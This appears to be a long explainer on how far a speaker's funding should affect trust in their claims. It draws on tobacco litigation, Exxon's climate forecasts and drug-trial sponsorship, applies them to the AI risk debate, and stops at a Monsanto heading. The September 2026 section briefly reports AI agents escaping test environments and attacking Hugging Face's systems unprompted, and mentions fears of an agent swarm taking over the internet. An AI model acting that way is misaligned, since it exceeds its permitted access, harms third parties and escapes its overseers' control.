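# When does a funding accusation carry weight? Tests from tobacco, climate, GM crops and vaping, applied to the AI risk debate

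## What is a funding accusation, and who is making them about AI?

A funding accusation is the claim that listeners should discount someone's view because of who pays them or what they stand to gain. Health campaigners made it against scientists who took tobacco money. Environmentalists made it against climate sceptics funded by oil companies and against researchers who defended genetically modified (GM) crops. The two sides of the long debate over vaping make it against each other. It is now one of the most common accusations in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), especially about whether advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

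Someone who makes a funding accusation points out that money, or some other advantage, ties a speaker to an interested party, and infers that the speaker's view deserves less weight. Accusers tend to work on establishing the tie, by tracing grants and shareholdings, and to treat the inference as obvious. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about philanthropy, objected to this when he told Roytburg (2025), for *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that some wealthy people thinking a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right as a matter of logic, but most listeners cannot check claims about advanced AI for themselves and have to go by how reliable the speakers are, which money can affect.

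### Conflict of interest, manufactured doubt, regulatory capture

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe other people an honest judgment but stand to gain if it comes out a certain way. A doctor who owns shares in the maker of a drug she prescribes has one, even if she prescribes the drug only to patients who need it. Showing that a speaker has a conflict of interest gives listeners a reason to check the speaker's claims, but it does not settle whether those claims are true.

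Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort, usually funded by an industry, to make settled evidence look unsettled. The tobacco industry is the standard case. In January 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, the big American cigarette makers took out an advertisement in some 400 newspapers. The advertisement denied there was proof and promised that the companies would pay for research. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but the companies kept telling the public into the 1990s that the question was open.

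Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. A 2008 American law on children's products shows how a rule can put small firms at a disadvantage. Congress passed it after the toymaker Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, some because of lead paint. The law required manufacturers to pay independent laboratories to test their products, but it let a company use its own laboratory if it kept the testers free of pressure from management. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's laboratories. A firm that sells a million copies of a doll can spread the cost of a test across all of them, while a carpenter who makes forty wooden trains has only forty sales to cover it. Small toymakers protested, and in 2011 Congress eased the requirements for them. Whether this was capture or just clumsy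 drafting is open to argument, but lead in toys was a real danger. A rule can protect the public and also shelter a large firm, so showing that a firm benefits from a rule does not show that the danger behind it is invented.

### Warners and sceptics

The warners are people and groups who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want it slowed, tested or regulated. Some run AI companies, most prominently Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Others work at such companies or at grant-funded nonprofits. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good. It goes back to a charity pledge that two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched in 2009. As Forlini (2026) explains in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, many of its adherents took jobs at the leading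 AI companies because they thought the technology both promising and very dangerous. The warners also include people outside the movement. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wants to pause AI development. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First that asked the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

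The sceptics think this danger is overstated, or oppose rules based on it. Some have an obvious stake, such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls the risks overblown, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI. They say that regulation entrenches the dominant companies, that a slowdown would give China the lead, and that exaggerated fear also harms people. They often cite nuclear power, where public alarm held back a source of energy far cleaner than coal. Other sceptics have no known tie to the industry, and a few are on the political left and regard talk of catastrophe as the industry's own hype.

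People at the same company can take opposing sides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for slower development, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped to finance a political group that opposes most regulation. Some OpenAI staff have given money to defeat that group's candidates.

### The three charges

One accusation is that donors have bought the people who warn about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg reported his claim that about $1 billion in "propaganda money" produced the American public's distrust of AI. Sacks took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI catastrophe and traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's foundation,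 then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on real risks. Both sides accept that large grants exist but disagree about what they did. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. That gap has many possible causes, and a poll cannot show that grants produced it.

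Another charge is that AI companies warn of danger to sell their products or capture their regulators. The sales charge rests on the idea that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and that it "is called 'existential risk.'" The capture charge is that Anthropic wants rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump make this accusation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reported that Moskovitz and another large donor to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. That overlap lets accusers combine the charge about donors with the charge about companies, though a donor buying an advocate and a firm shaping a law are different acts that leave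 different evidence.

The remaining accusation is the opposite one, that industry pays people to play down the danger of AI. People who make this accusation of manufactured doubt point to AI investors' political spending and to paid social media campaigns. In one such campaign, agencies offered influencers $5,000 a video to talk up the threat of Chinese AI, according to the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), which was quoting the magazine WIRED.

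### September 2026

People made all three charges at the same time in September 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments over the summer. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research.

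On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added: "This is not a marketing stunt." He was answering a funding accusation before anyone had made it, and he later told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), replied in public that Coxon was right. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that there is a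 more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. Within a day or so the posts had over 100 million views.

Amodei followed on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this at once. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states such as China. He too expected the accusation, writing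 that Anthropic's support for regulation "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated psychological operation, or "psyop", tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI catastrophe whose resignation was part of an organised media strategy, though he said Coxon's fears seemed sincere. A week later the Foundation for Freedom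 Online, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), compared AI safety researchers to the specialists in online disinformation whom it accuses of censorship, and called them a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts.

Defenders of the warners made similar accusations in return. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued from a collection of tweets that much of the campaign against AI safety came from accounts with ties to the industry or the White House, and concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He conceded that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings. The newsletter Obsolete argued that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. The size of the audience shows that many people found Coxon's message worth passing on, which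 would be hard to achieve with money alone, but we can infer little from it about why he wrote the message or who helped him.

The accusers also contradicted one another. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics who suspect regulatory capture think the same leaders were asking for regulation that would make them richer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most careful version of this second argument. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but still thinks the proposals in Amodei's essay "all benefit Anthropic". If Karpf is right, Amodei's interest is a good reason to keep him from writing the rules, but a much weaker reason to think the danger is imaginary.

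### The money on each side

Both camps have plenty of money. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that AI-focused super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had spent $72.3 million on the midterms by 6 November 2026. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to the main industry network, Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of a safety network. Not all of the $44.4 million is warners' money, because the populist groups, whose donors include teachers' unions, object mainly to who controls AI and not to the technology. The larger total also doesn't prove that the safety side is richer. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according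 to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). They had spent only $28.4 million of it by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), though that is slightly more than Gage's later figure for the whole industry side.

The existence of money therefore cannot decide between the camps. A listener who threw out every view with a financial interest behind it would have to throw out Huang's along with Amodei's, and would be no wiser about whether AI is dangerous. The disputes over tobacco, climate change, GM crops and vaping suggest five tests that go further:

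- Documents test: do private records show that the speaker knew the public claim was false?
- Prior-position test: did the speaker hold the view before the money came?
- Against-interest test: has the speaker said or done things that cost them or their funder something?
- Refuted-claims test: were the speaker's checkable claims shown to be false, and did the speaker correct them or go on repeating them?
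- Independent-agreement test: do qualified people who do not share the funding reach the same view?

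## How much should a speaker's funding change what a listener believes?

A speaker's funding matters when the listener has to take the speaker's word for something. If the listener can check an argument, who paid for it doesn't change how good it is.

### Arguments and testimony

Logicians call an attack on a speaker's interests a circumstantial ad hominem. Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, because a person with a selfish motive can still be right. Hitchcock defends it in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. He accepts that showing a speaker is biased does not prove the claim false, but he thinks people who bring up a speaker's interests are rarely trying to do that and are instead warning others to examine the claim more closely. One of his examples is a 2005 talk on climate change by Howard Barker of the Meteorological Service of Canada. Barker told his audience that people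 with much to lose from a change of policy were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When asked what they should conclude, he said that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested to him that the point of such a remark was to make people scrutinise the critics' arguments, and Barker agreed.

But Barker's two answers affect a listener differently. Someone who thinks the critics don't care about the truth may stop reading them, while someone who thinks they need scrutiny has to read them more closely. Accusers in the AI debate also switch between these two answers. Trump, who spoke in September of both a conspiracy and a hoax, came close to the mistake that Hitchcock considers rare.

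The blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority* shows why the distinction between argument and assertion matters. In its first example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. Their listener thinks the geologist is 90% likely to be right and the boy 10%, which is sensible because he has nothing else to judge by. In the second example, two people make surprising statements about physics. One gives a detailed explanation with references, and the other gives an argument full of leaps. The listener can now compare the explanations, so he has much less need to know who is talking.

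But few listeners can check everything, and even a published study that looks like an open argument rests partly on trust. In 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published a trial which found that the painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug. According to The New Republic, all the trial's authors had financial ties to Merck, which made Vioxx. In 2005 the journal's editors announced that the authors had wrongly left out data on three Vioxx patients who had heart attacks. No reader could have discovered this by studying the article. A Bayesian account of argument, which treats beliefs as probabilities, allows for such cases. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) explains that, on this account, the value of an argument's quality depends on the reliability of its source, and vice versa.

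Claims about AI also include both arguments and testimony. Anyone can examine Amodei's argument that AI which speeds up the building of its successors will be hard to control. But when Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, he was reporting what he had learned from his colleagues, which most readers could not check. Coxon's pay, shares and friends matter much more in judging that report than they would in judging an argument like Amodei's.

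### A worked example

We can work out how much a speaker's word is worth if we can estimate its likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The listener multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Let X be the claim that a certain food additive is safe, and suppose a listener has no idea whether it is, so the odds are even. An independent toxicologist would affirm X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the toxicologist affirms X, the listener's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and their belief in X rises from 50% to 80%.

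Now suppose the speaker works for the company that makes the additive. She would affirm X with probability 0.99 if it is true and 0.90 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.1, so belief in X rises to 52%. She might be right, and she might know more about the additive than anyone else. But she would be almost as likely to affirm X if it were false, so the listener learns very little from hearing her say it.

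A listener should therefore more or less ignore a captured speaker, meaning one whose pay largely determines what she will say, but should not believe the opposite of what she says. Her assurance that the additive is safe would count against its safety only if she were more likely to give it when the additive was dangerous. That can happen if, for example, a company hires experts to defend a product only after its own tests have gone badly. The accuser would then need evidence about when the company hires experts, not just evidence that it pays them.

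If the company's employee says instead that the additive is unsafe, belief in X falls from 50% to 9%, because she would say this with probability 0.01 if X is true and 0.10 if it is false, a ratio of one tenth. The same statement from the independent toxicologist would have lowered belief only to 20%. If the toxicologist calls the additive safe and the employee calls it unsafe, and they reached their views separately, the odds that it is safe are 4 times one tenth, or 0.4 to 1. The employee's admission outweighs the toxicologist's opinion, and the listener should believe that the additive is safe with a probability of about 29%.

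Political scientists have noticed the same thing about advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, used a model from Calvert (1985), *The value of biased information*, to argue that leaders can learn something from a biased adviser that a neutral one cannot tell them. If an adviser who has always favoured a policy suddenly opposes it, the leader has good reason to think the policy will go badly. Courts accept some second-hand statements against the speaker's own interest for a similar reason. Admissions are rare, though, and with these numbers the employee would make one only about 5 or 6 times in 100.

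By the same arithmetic, it would take fifteen paid speakers, all affirming X, to move the listener as far as one independent toxicologist, and that assumes each of the fifteen made up their own mind. If they were all repeating the same briefing, the other fourteen would add nothing to the first.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on both probabilities in each ratio. Accusers usually offer evidence for only one of them, by showing that people who take an industry's money nearly always say what the industry likes. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry, or 92%, favoured the sponsor's product. Honest researchers might get that result too if companies ran big trials only on drugs they had good reason to think would work. To measure the effect of the money, researchers have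 to compare sponsored and unsponsored work on the same question.

### The funding effect

The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. A striking measurement comes from Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, on whether other people's smoke harms health. Two assessors graded the quality of the articles without knowing who had written them or the purpose of the study. Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of these. When Barnes and Bero analysed these ties alongside each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only the ties were associated with finding passive smoking harmless.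 The odds that an author with such ties would reach this conclusion were about 88 times the odds for other authors. The sample was small, so this figure is very uncertain, but the lower end of the confidence interval was above 16.

We can't tell from this how the money affected any particular author. Barnes and Bero counted people as affiliated if they had taken tobacco funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities, and the companies may well have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, which is known as industrial selection. Whether the money changed authors' views or went to people who already held them hardly mattered to a reader in 1995 deciding whether to trust a review, because an author's tie to the industry was a better guide to the conclusion than the quality of the article.

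The effect is much smaller in medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the international medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers in its latest version, from 2017. Together these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to find that the drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions. Only four papers covered side effects, too few to draw a conclusion.

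Cochrane also looked for the reason, but the usual weaknesses in study methods did not explain it. The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and they were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The 34% here probably differs from the 88-fold odds in the tobacco reviews partly because a drug trial has a written plan and often a regulator watching, while a reviewer can choose which studies to believe. The two numbers are also different measures, and odds ratios look more dramatic when the outcome is common.

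Averages like these could arise because companies sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for fourteen trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor came out ahead in one. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker or marketer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same drugs without that involvement. It was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement.

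Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign in the records that sponsors had picked more favourable doses or patients. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been publicly registered in advance. So the published evidence as a whole was slanted, and misled readers who trusted it, even though the individual researchers were probably not lying.

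Funding can also push people towards alarm. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, cites a study in which academics with financial conflicts of interest rated the health risks of a pandemic nearly six times higher than academics without them. In the other direction, it cites a review in which researchers with ties to the sugar industry were five times more likely to find no link between sugary drinks and obesity. Fear helps companies that sell a remedy and hurts those that sell the suspected cause. Both patterns matter for AI because some companies sell the suspected cause as well as a remedy.

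### Should readers mark down funded research?

According to Krimsky (2018), scientists and doctors gave little attention to conflicts of interest before 1980. Once journals began asking authors to declare their financial interests, some scientists objected. Rothman (1993), in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, compared the practice to the anti-communist campaign of the 1950s, when an association could be enough to ruin someone. He still objected seven years later as editor of the journal Epidemiology, complaining in AlterNet's *Do Corporate Dollars Strangle Scientific Research?* (2000) that disclosure taught readers that "credentials, not science, is what they should focus on". Krimsky defended disclosure in the same article, suggesting that if two academics published a favourable study of a "safe" cigarette, readers would first ask who had paid for it.

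Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, make a narrower and stronger objection than Rothman's. Some reviewers of medical evidence automatically treat industry-funded trials as having a high risk of bias. Lima and colleagues think this is misguided, because such trials usually have more money and closer supervision, and do as well as other trials or better on the standard checks. They agree that industry-funded trials come out suspiciously positive, but blame this on things the standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a placebo when a good treatment already exists, putting a favourable spin on weak results, and not publishing bad ones. They advise reading the methods and results and skipping the trial authors' interpretation.

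This advice works well against spin, which a careful reader can see. It works less well against missing trials, which Oostrom found to be the main problem in psychiatric drugs, because a reader can't tell from one article that others went unpublished. That is the best argument for counting financial ties. People who make it agree that readers should judge a study on its merits, but point out that the merits are often hard to see. They would ask how much the sponsor stands to gain, and whether it needs an accurate answer for its own purposes or only a convenient one. They would also ask whether it has biased research before, how easily someone could manipulate this sort of study, and whether anyone is supervising it. Depending on the answers, a financial tie could make a study less credible, make no difference, or even make it more credible. A tobacco company's review of passive smoking does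 badly on nearly all of these questions. A trial that a drug company has registered in advance and must defend to a regulator does much better.

A similar dispute arose over chemical safety. In *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, Conrad and Becker proposed ten criteria for judging a study regardless of who funded it, and they called criteria based on funding "unscientific". Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues (2011), in *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, agreed that the problem was urgent but objected that the proposal did not address the conflict of interest itself. They also criticised Conrad and Becker for dismissing third-party testing of chemicals as too costly and complicated.

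*Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes a procedure that a working group of 20 experts developed for people who review medical evidence. The reviewer answers a series of questions about each trial's funders and main researchers, then decides whether there is "notable concern". The reviewer can then compare the trials that raise concern with those that don't, or check whether the overall conclusion holds when the trials of concern are left out. Funding is thus a reason to examine a trial more closely, and the reviewer uses the data to judge whether it made a difference. This only works if there are enough trials without a conflict to compare with, which is rare outside medicine.

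Readers already discount research because of its funding, whether or not they should. Scientific American's *Doctors versus Big Pharma* describes an experiment in which doctors had less confidence in a trial when they thought industry had paid for it, even if it seemed as rigorous as others. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave clinicians a description of an imaginary antidepressant study, and those who read that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest rated it 31% less credible. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found that attacking a scientist's motives changed people's attitudes to a claim, while calling the scientist sloppy or badly educated did not. Funding accusations are therefore tempting, because they can sway an audience even if the accuser knows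 nothing about the evidence, and they take much less work than finding a mistake.

### Four charges and the tests that bear on them

Calling someone "bought" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them may be useless for another. Accusations in the AI debate, whether against donors, AI companies or the industry's defenders, can take any of these forms.

| Charge | What the accuser alleges | Tests that bear on it most |
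|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The speaker knows that the claim is false | Documents, refuted-claims |
| Bent judgment | The speaker is sincere, but the money has swayed them | Prior-position, against-interest, refuted-claims |
| Selection of convenient voices | The speaker would say the same unpaid, but the funder decides who gets heard | Independent-agreement |
| Self-serving policy | The danger may be real, but the speaker wants a remedy that suits them | Against-interest, independent-agreement |

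Deceit is the most serious charge and the hardest for outsiders to prove, since a liar and an honest person who is mistaken may say the same thing. Private records can show whether the speaker believed the claim. Repeating a claim after seeing it refuted is also grounds for suspicion, though stubborn people do this without being paid.

Private documents are much less help when the accusation is that money biased a speaker's judgment, because biased speakers usually believe what they say, and their letters will match their public statements. It helps more to know what the speaker thought before they were funded. If they already held the view, the money did not create it, though it may have made the view harder to give up. Disappointing a funder, or correcting mistakes that favoured the funder, is better evidence of independent judgment.

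A funder can mislead the public by selecting convenient speakers, even if none of them is dishonest or biased. The toxicologist in the earlier example affirms X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose a company can consult ten such people, who reach their opinions separately, and puts forward one who says that the additive is safe. If it is safe, the company is practically certain to find someone. If it is not, the chance of finding at least one is still 89%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a listener who knows how the company chose its expert should raise their belief from 50% to only about 53%. This is almost the same as for the company's own employee, even though the expert is independent and honest. The expert would also easily pass the prior-position test, because the company chose them for a view they already held. The listener needs to know what the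 other nine think, so the independent-agreement test matters most here.

Karpf accuses Amodei of proposing self-serving policies. That is a separate question from whether Amodei is right about the danger, so experts who agree only that the danger is real have not answered the accusation. The useful evidence is whether a firm's proposal would place a burden on it that its rivals would not bear, and whether people with no stake in the firm support that particular remedy.

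## Did the accused privately know that their claim was false?

To prove that someone lied, an accuser has to show what that person believed when they spoke. The documents test relies on private records such as memos, letters and emails. The accuser needs a public claim definite enough to be false, and a record showing that whoever made or approved it knew it was false at the time. Dates and names matter as much as the wording, because people change their minds and people in a large company don't read every memo.

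### Cigarettes

In 1999 the US government sued the big cigarette makers under a law designed to fight organised crime, accusing them of defrauding smokers for decades. The trial produced almost 14,000 exhibits, many from the companies' own files. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the companies had "falsely denied, distorted and minimized" the harm that smoking does.

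The tobacco companies opened their campaign in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they wrote that "we believe the products we make are not injurious to health". By then they had documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief that summarizes Judge Kessler's findings. Eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the research for the company and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

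Parts of the advertisement may still have been honest. Kessler found that scientists had not yet reached a consensus in the 1950s, and the companies argued at trial that their promises were honest when they made them. A cautious person could have said in 1954 that the case was unproven. It is harder to defend the companies for professing belief in their product while their chemists were filing reports like Teague's. The companies also went on denying in public that smoking caused lung cancer after they knew there was a scientific consensus that it did. Kessler found that they knew this by January 1964 at the latest, and she repeated the finding in a 2012 opinion in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

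The contradiction is plainer on other subjects, as in these examples from the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), which upheld most of Kessler's judgment on appeal.

| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in pregnancy | 1969: Philip Morris's head of research gives its president, Joseph Cullman, information about the danger | 1971: Cullman denies on television that cigarettes are a hazard to pregnant women or their infants |
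| Addiction | 1963: Brown & Williamson's top lawyer writes that the firm is "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug" | 1982: the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, likens the attachment to smoking to a fondness for tennis, candy or hamburgers |
| Addiction | 1991: Reynolds researchers write that "we are basically in the nicotine business" | 1994: a Tobacco Institute official says on television that there is "no chemical addiction" to nicotine |

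Only the row about pregnancy shows the same man hearing one thing and saying another. Kessler had a few records of that kind, and a letter in which the Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned its president that someone might find "that we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". But she mostly inferred what the executives knew. Company researchers had established that smoking was harmful and addictive, memos accepting this had circulated for years, and then a chief executive or research director said the opposite in public. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that people so senior did not know. The appeal judges agreed that a court could draw this inference without proof that a particular memo had reached a particular executive.

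William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he never met a colleague there who said smoking didn't cause disease. When he talked to executives about the evidence, they discussed how to respond to it, not whether it was right. The company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, and he took this as an admission that its existing cigarettes were making people ill.

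On appeal the companies' lawyers argued about intent and said they had not challenged any of Kessler's findings of fact. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that nobody had found any individual to have said something they believed to be false. Altria Group, the parent of Philip Morris, asked in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a corporation can intend to defraud if no particular person in it did. This is a real difficulty. If a chemist knows that a product is dangerous and a press officer who has never met the chemist sincerely calls it safe, the company has misled people but it is hard to say who lied. The appeal judges also doubted that the knowledge of different employees could be added up to make one guilty mind. They upheld the judgment because they thought the evidence showed that the senior people who made and approved the statements knew they were false.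 The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In 1981 an independent study linked other people's smoke to lung cancer. The Tobacco Institute claimed in advertisements that the study contained a statistical error. Industry consultants told the institute and two tobacco companies that the study was correct and that the institute knew there was no such error. On appeal, the tobacco companies pointed out that there was no scientific consensus on passive smoking until 1986. The judges replied that this didn't matter, because the question was what the companies themselves knew. By the same reasoning, someone who denies what nearly all experts accept is not lying if they sincerely disagree.

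Kessler found that the government had failed to prove another of its accusations, that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon's scientists began warning their managers about global warming in 1977, and journalists uncovered their memos in 2015. Some of the memos contain forecasts, which can be checked against what happened. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes did this in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) for every forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues.

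For each projection they compared the predicted rate of warming with the measured rate from the year of publication up to 2019. A forecaster can get the physics right and still miss because people burned more or less fuel than expected, so they also compared how much warming the projection implied for a given increase in trapped heat. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between forecast and measurement was within the statistical margin of error. They then gave each projection a skill score, which measures how far it improves on a forecaster who simply assumes that the temperature won't change:

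skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 100%, and one no better than assuming no change scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. An earlier assessment of 18 academic and government projections found an average of 69%. Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate, depending on the counting method. They averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and independent scientists' projections averaged 0.19°C. The earliest projection, from 1977, was the worst. It overestimated warming and scored minus 22%, worse than assuming no change.

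The company said publicly that nobody could make such forecasts. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that "we do not really know" how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would differ from those of 450. A 1982 projection by Exxon's own scientists implied a difference of 1.3°C. Company scientists had also estimated that man-made warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) announced that it had detected a human effect. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that uncertainty limited anyone's ability to determine the human role.

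The accuracy of the forecasts is the most striking result, but the scientists' confidence is better evidence of deceit. Nobody in 1982 could know that a forecast would turn out right, and a chief executive could honestly have thought his scientists' models were crude. But the projections had a margin of error of about 21% either way, which ruled out zero warming, and Supran and colleagues found no document in which company scientists suggested that man-made warming would not happen. A 1988 internal memo also described a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Executives had some support from their own researchers for saying that the size of the warming was uncertain, but none for saying that it might not be man-made.

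This case is still weaker than the one against the cigarette makers. The internal forecasts date mostly from 1977 to 1985 and the best-known denials from the late 1990s onwards, when other people were in charge. Five of the 12 documents were papers in the open scientific literature, so the company did not hide the science the way the cigarette makers hid their nicotine research. And nobody had yet cross-examined the executives on what they had read, as lawyers could in Kessler's court.

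ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. When the study came out, a spokesman said that "those who talk about how 'Exxon Knew' are wrong in their conclusions" and cited a New York judge who had praised the company's staff in 2019 as careful and diligent. That trial was about whether Exxon had misled investors over how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of its part in climate change. In 2015 the company had accused journalists of picking out damaging phrases, and it put many of the documents online in full. Publishing them was the right kind of answer to the documents test, but here the full documents made things worse for the company, because Supran and colleagues drew on its own archive for their study.

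Supran and colleagues have a stake too. Two of them had given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in such companies, and the group received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has backed climate campaigns. They declared the lawsuits and the campaigning in the article. The forecasts and the temperature records are public, so a suspicious reader can redo the comparison.

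### Monsanto's ghostwriters

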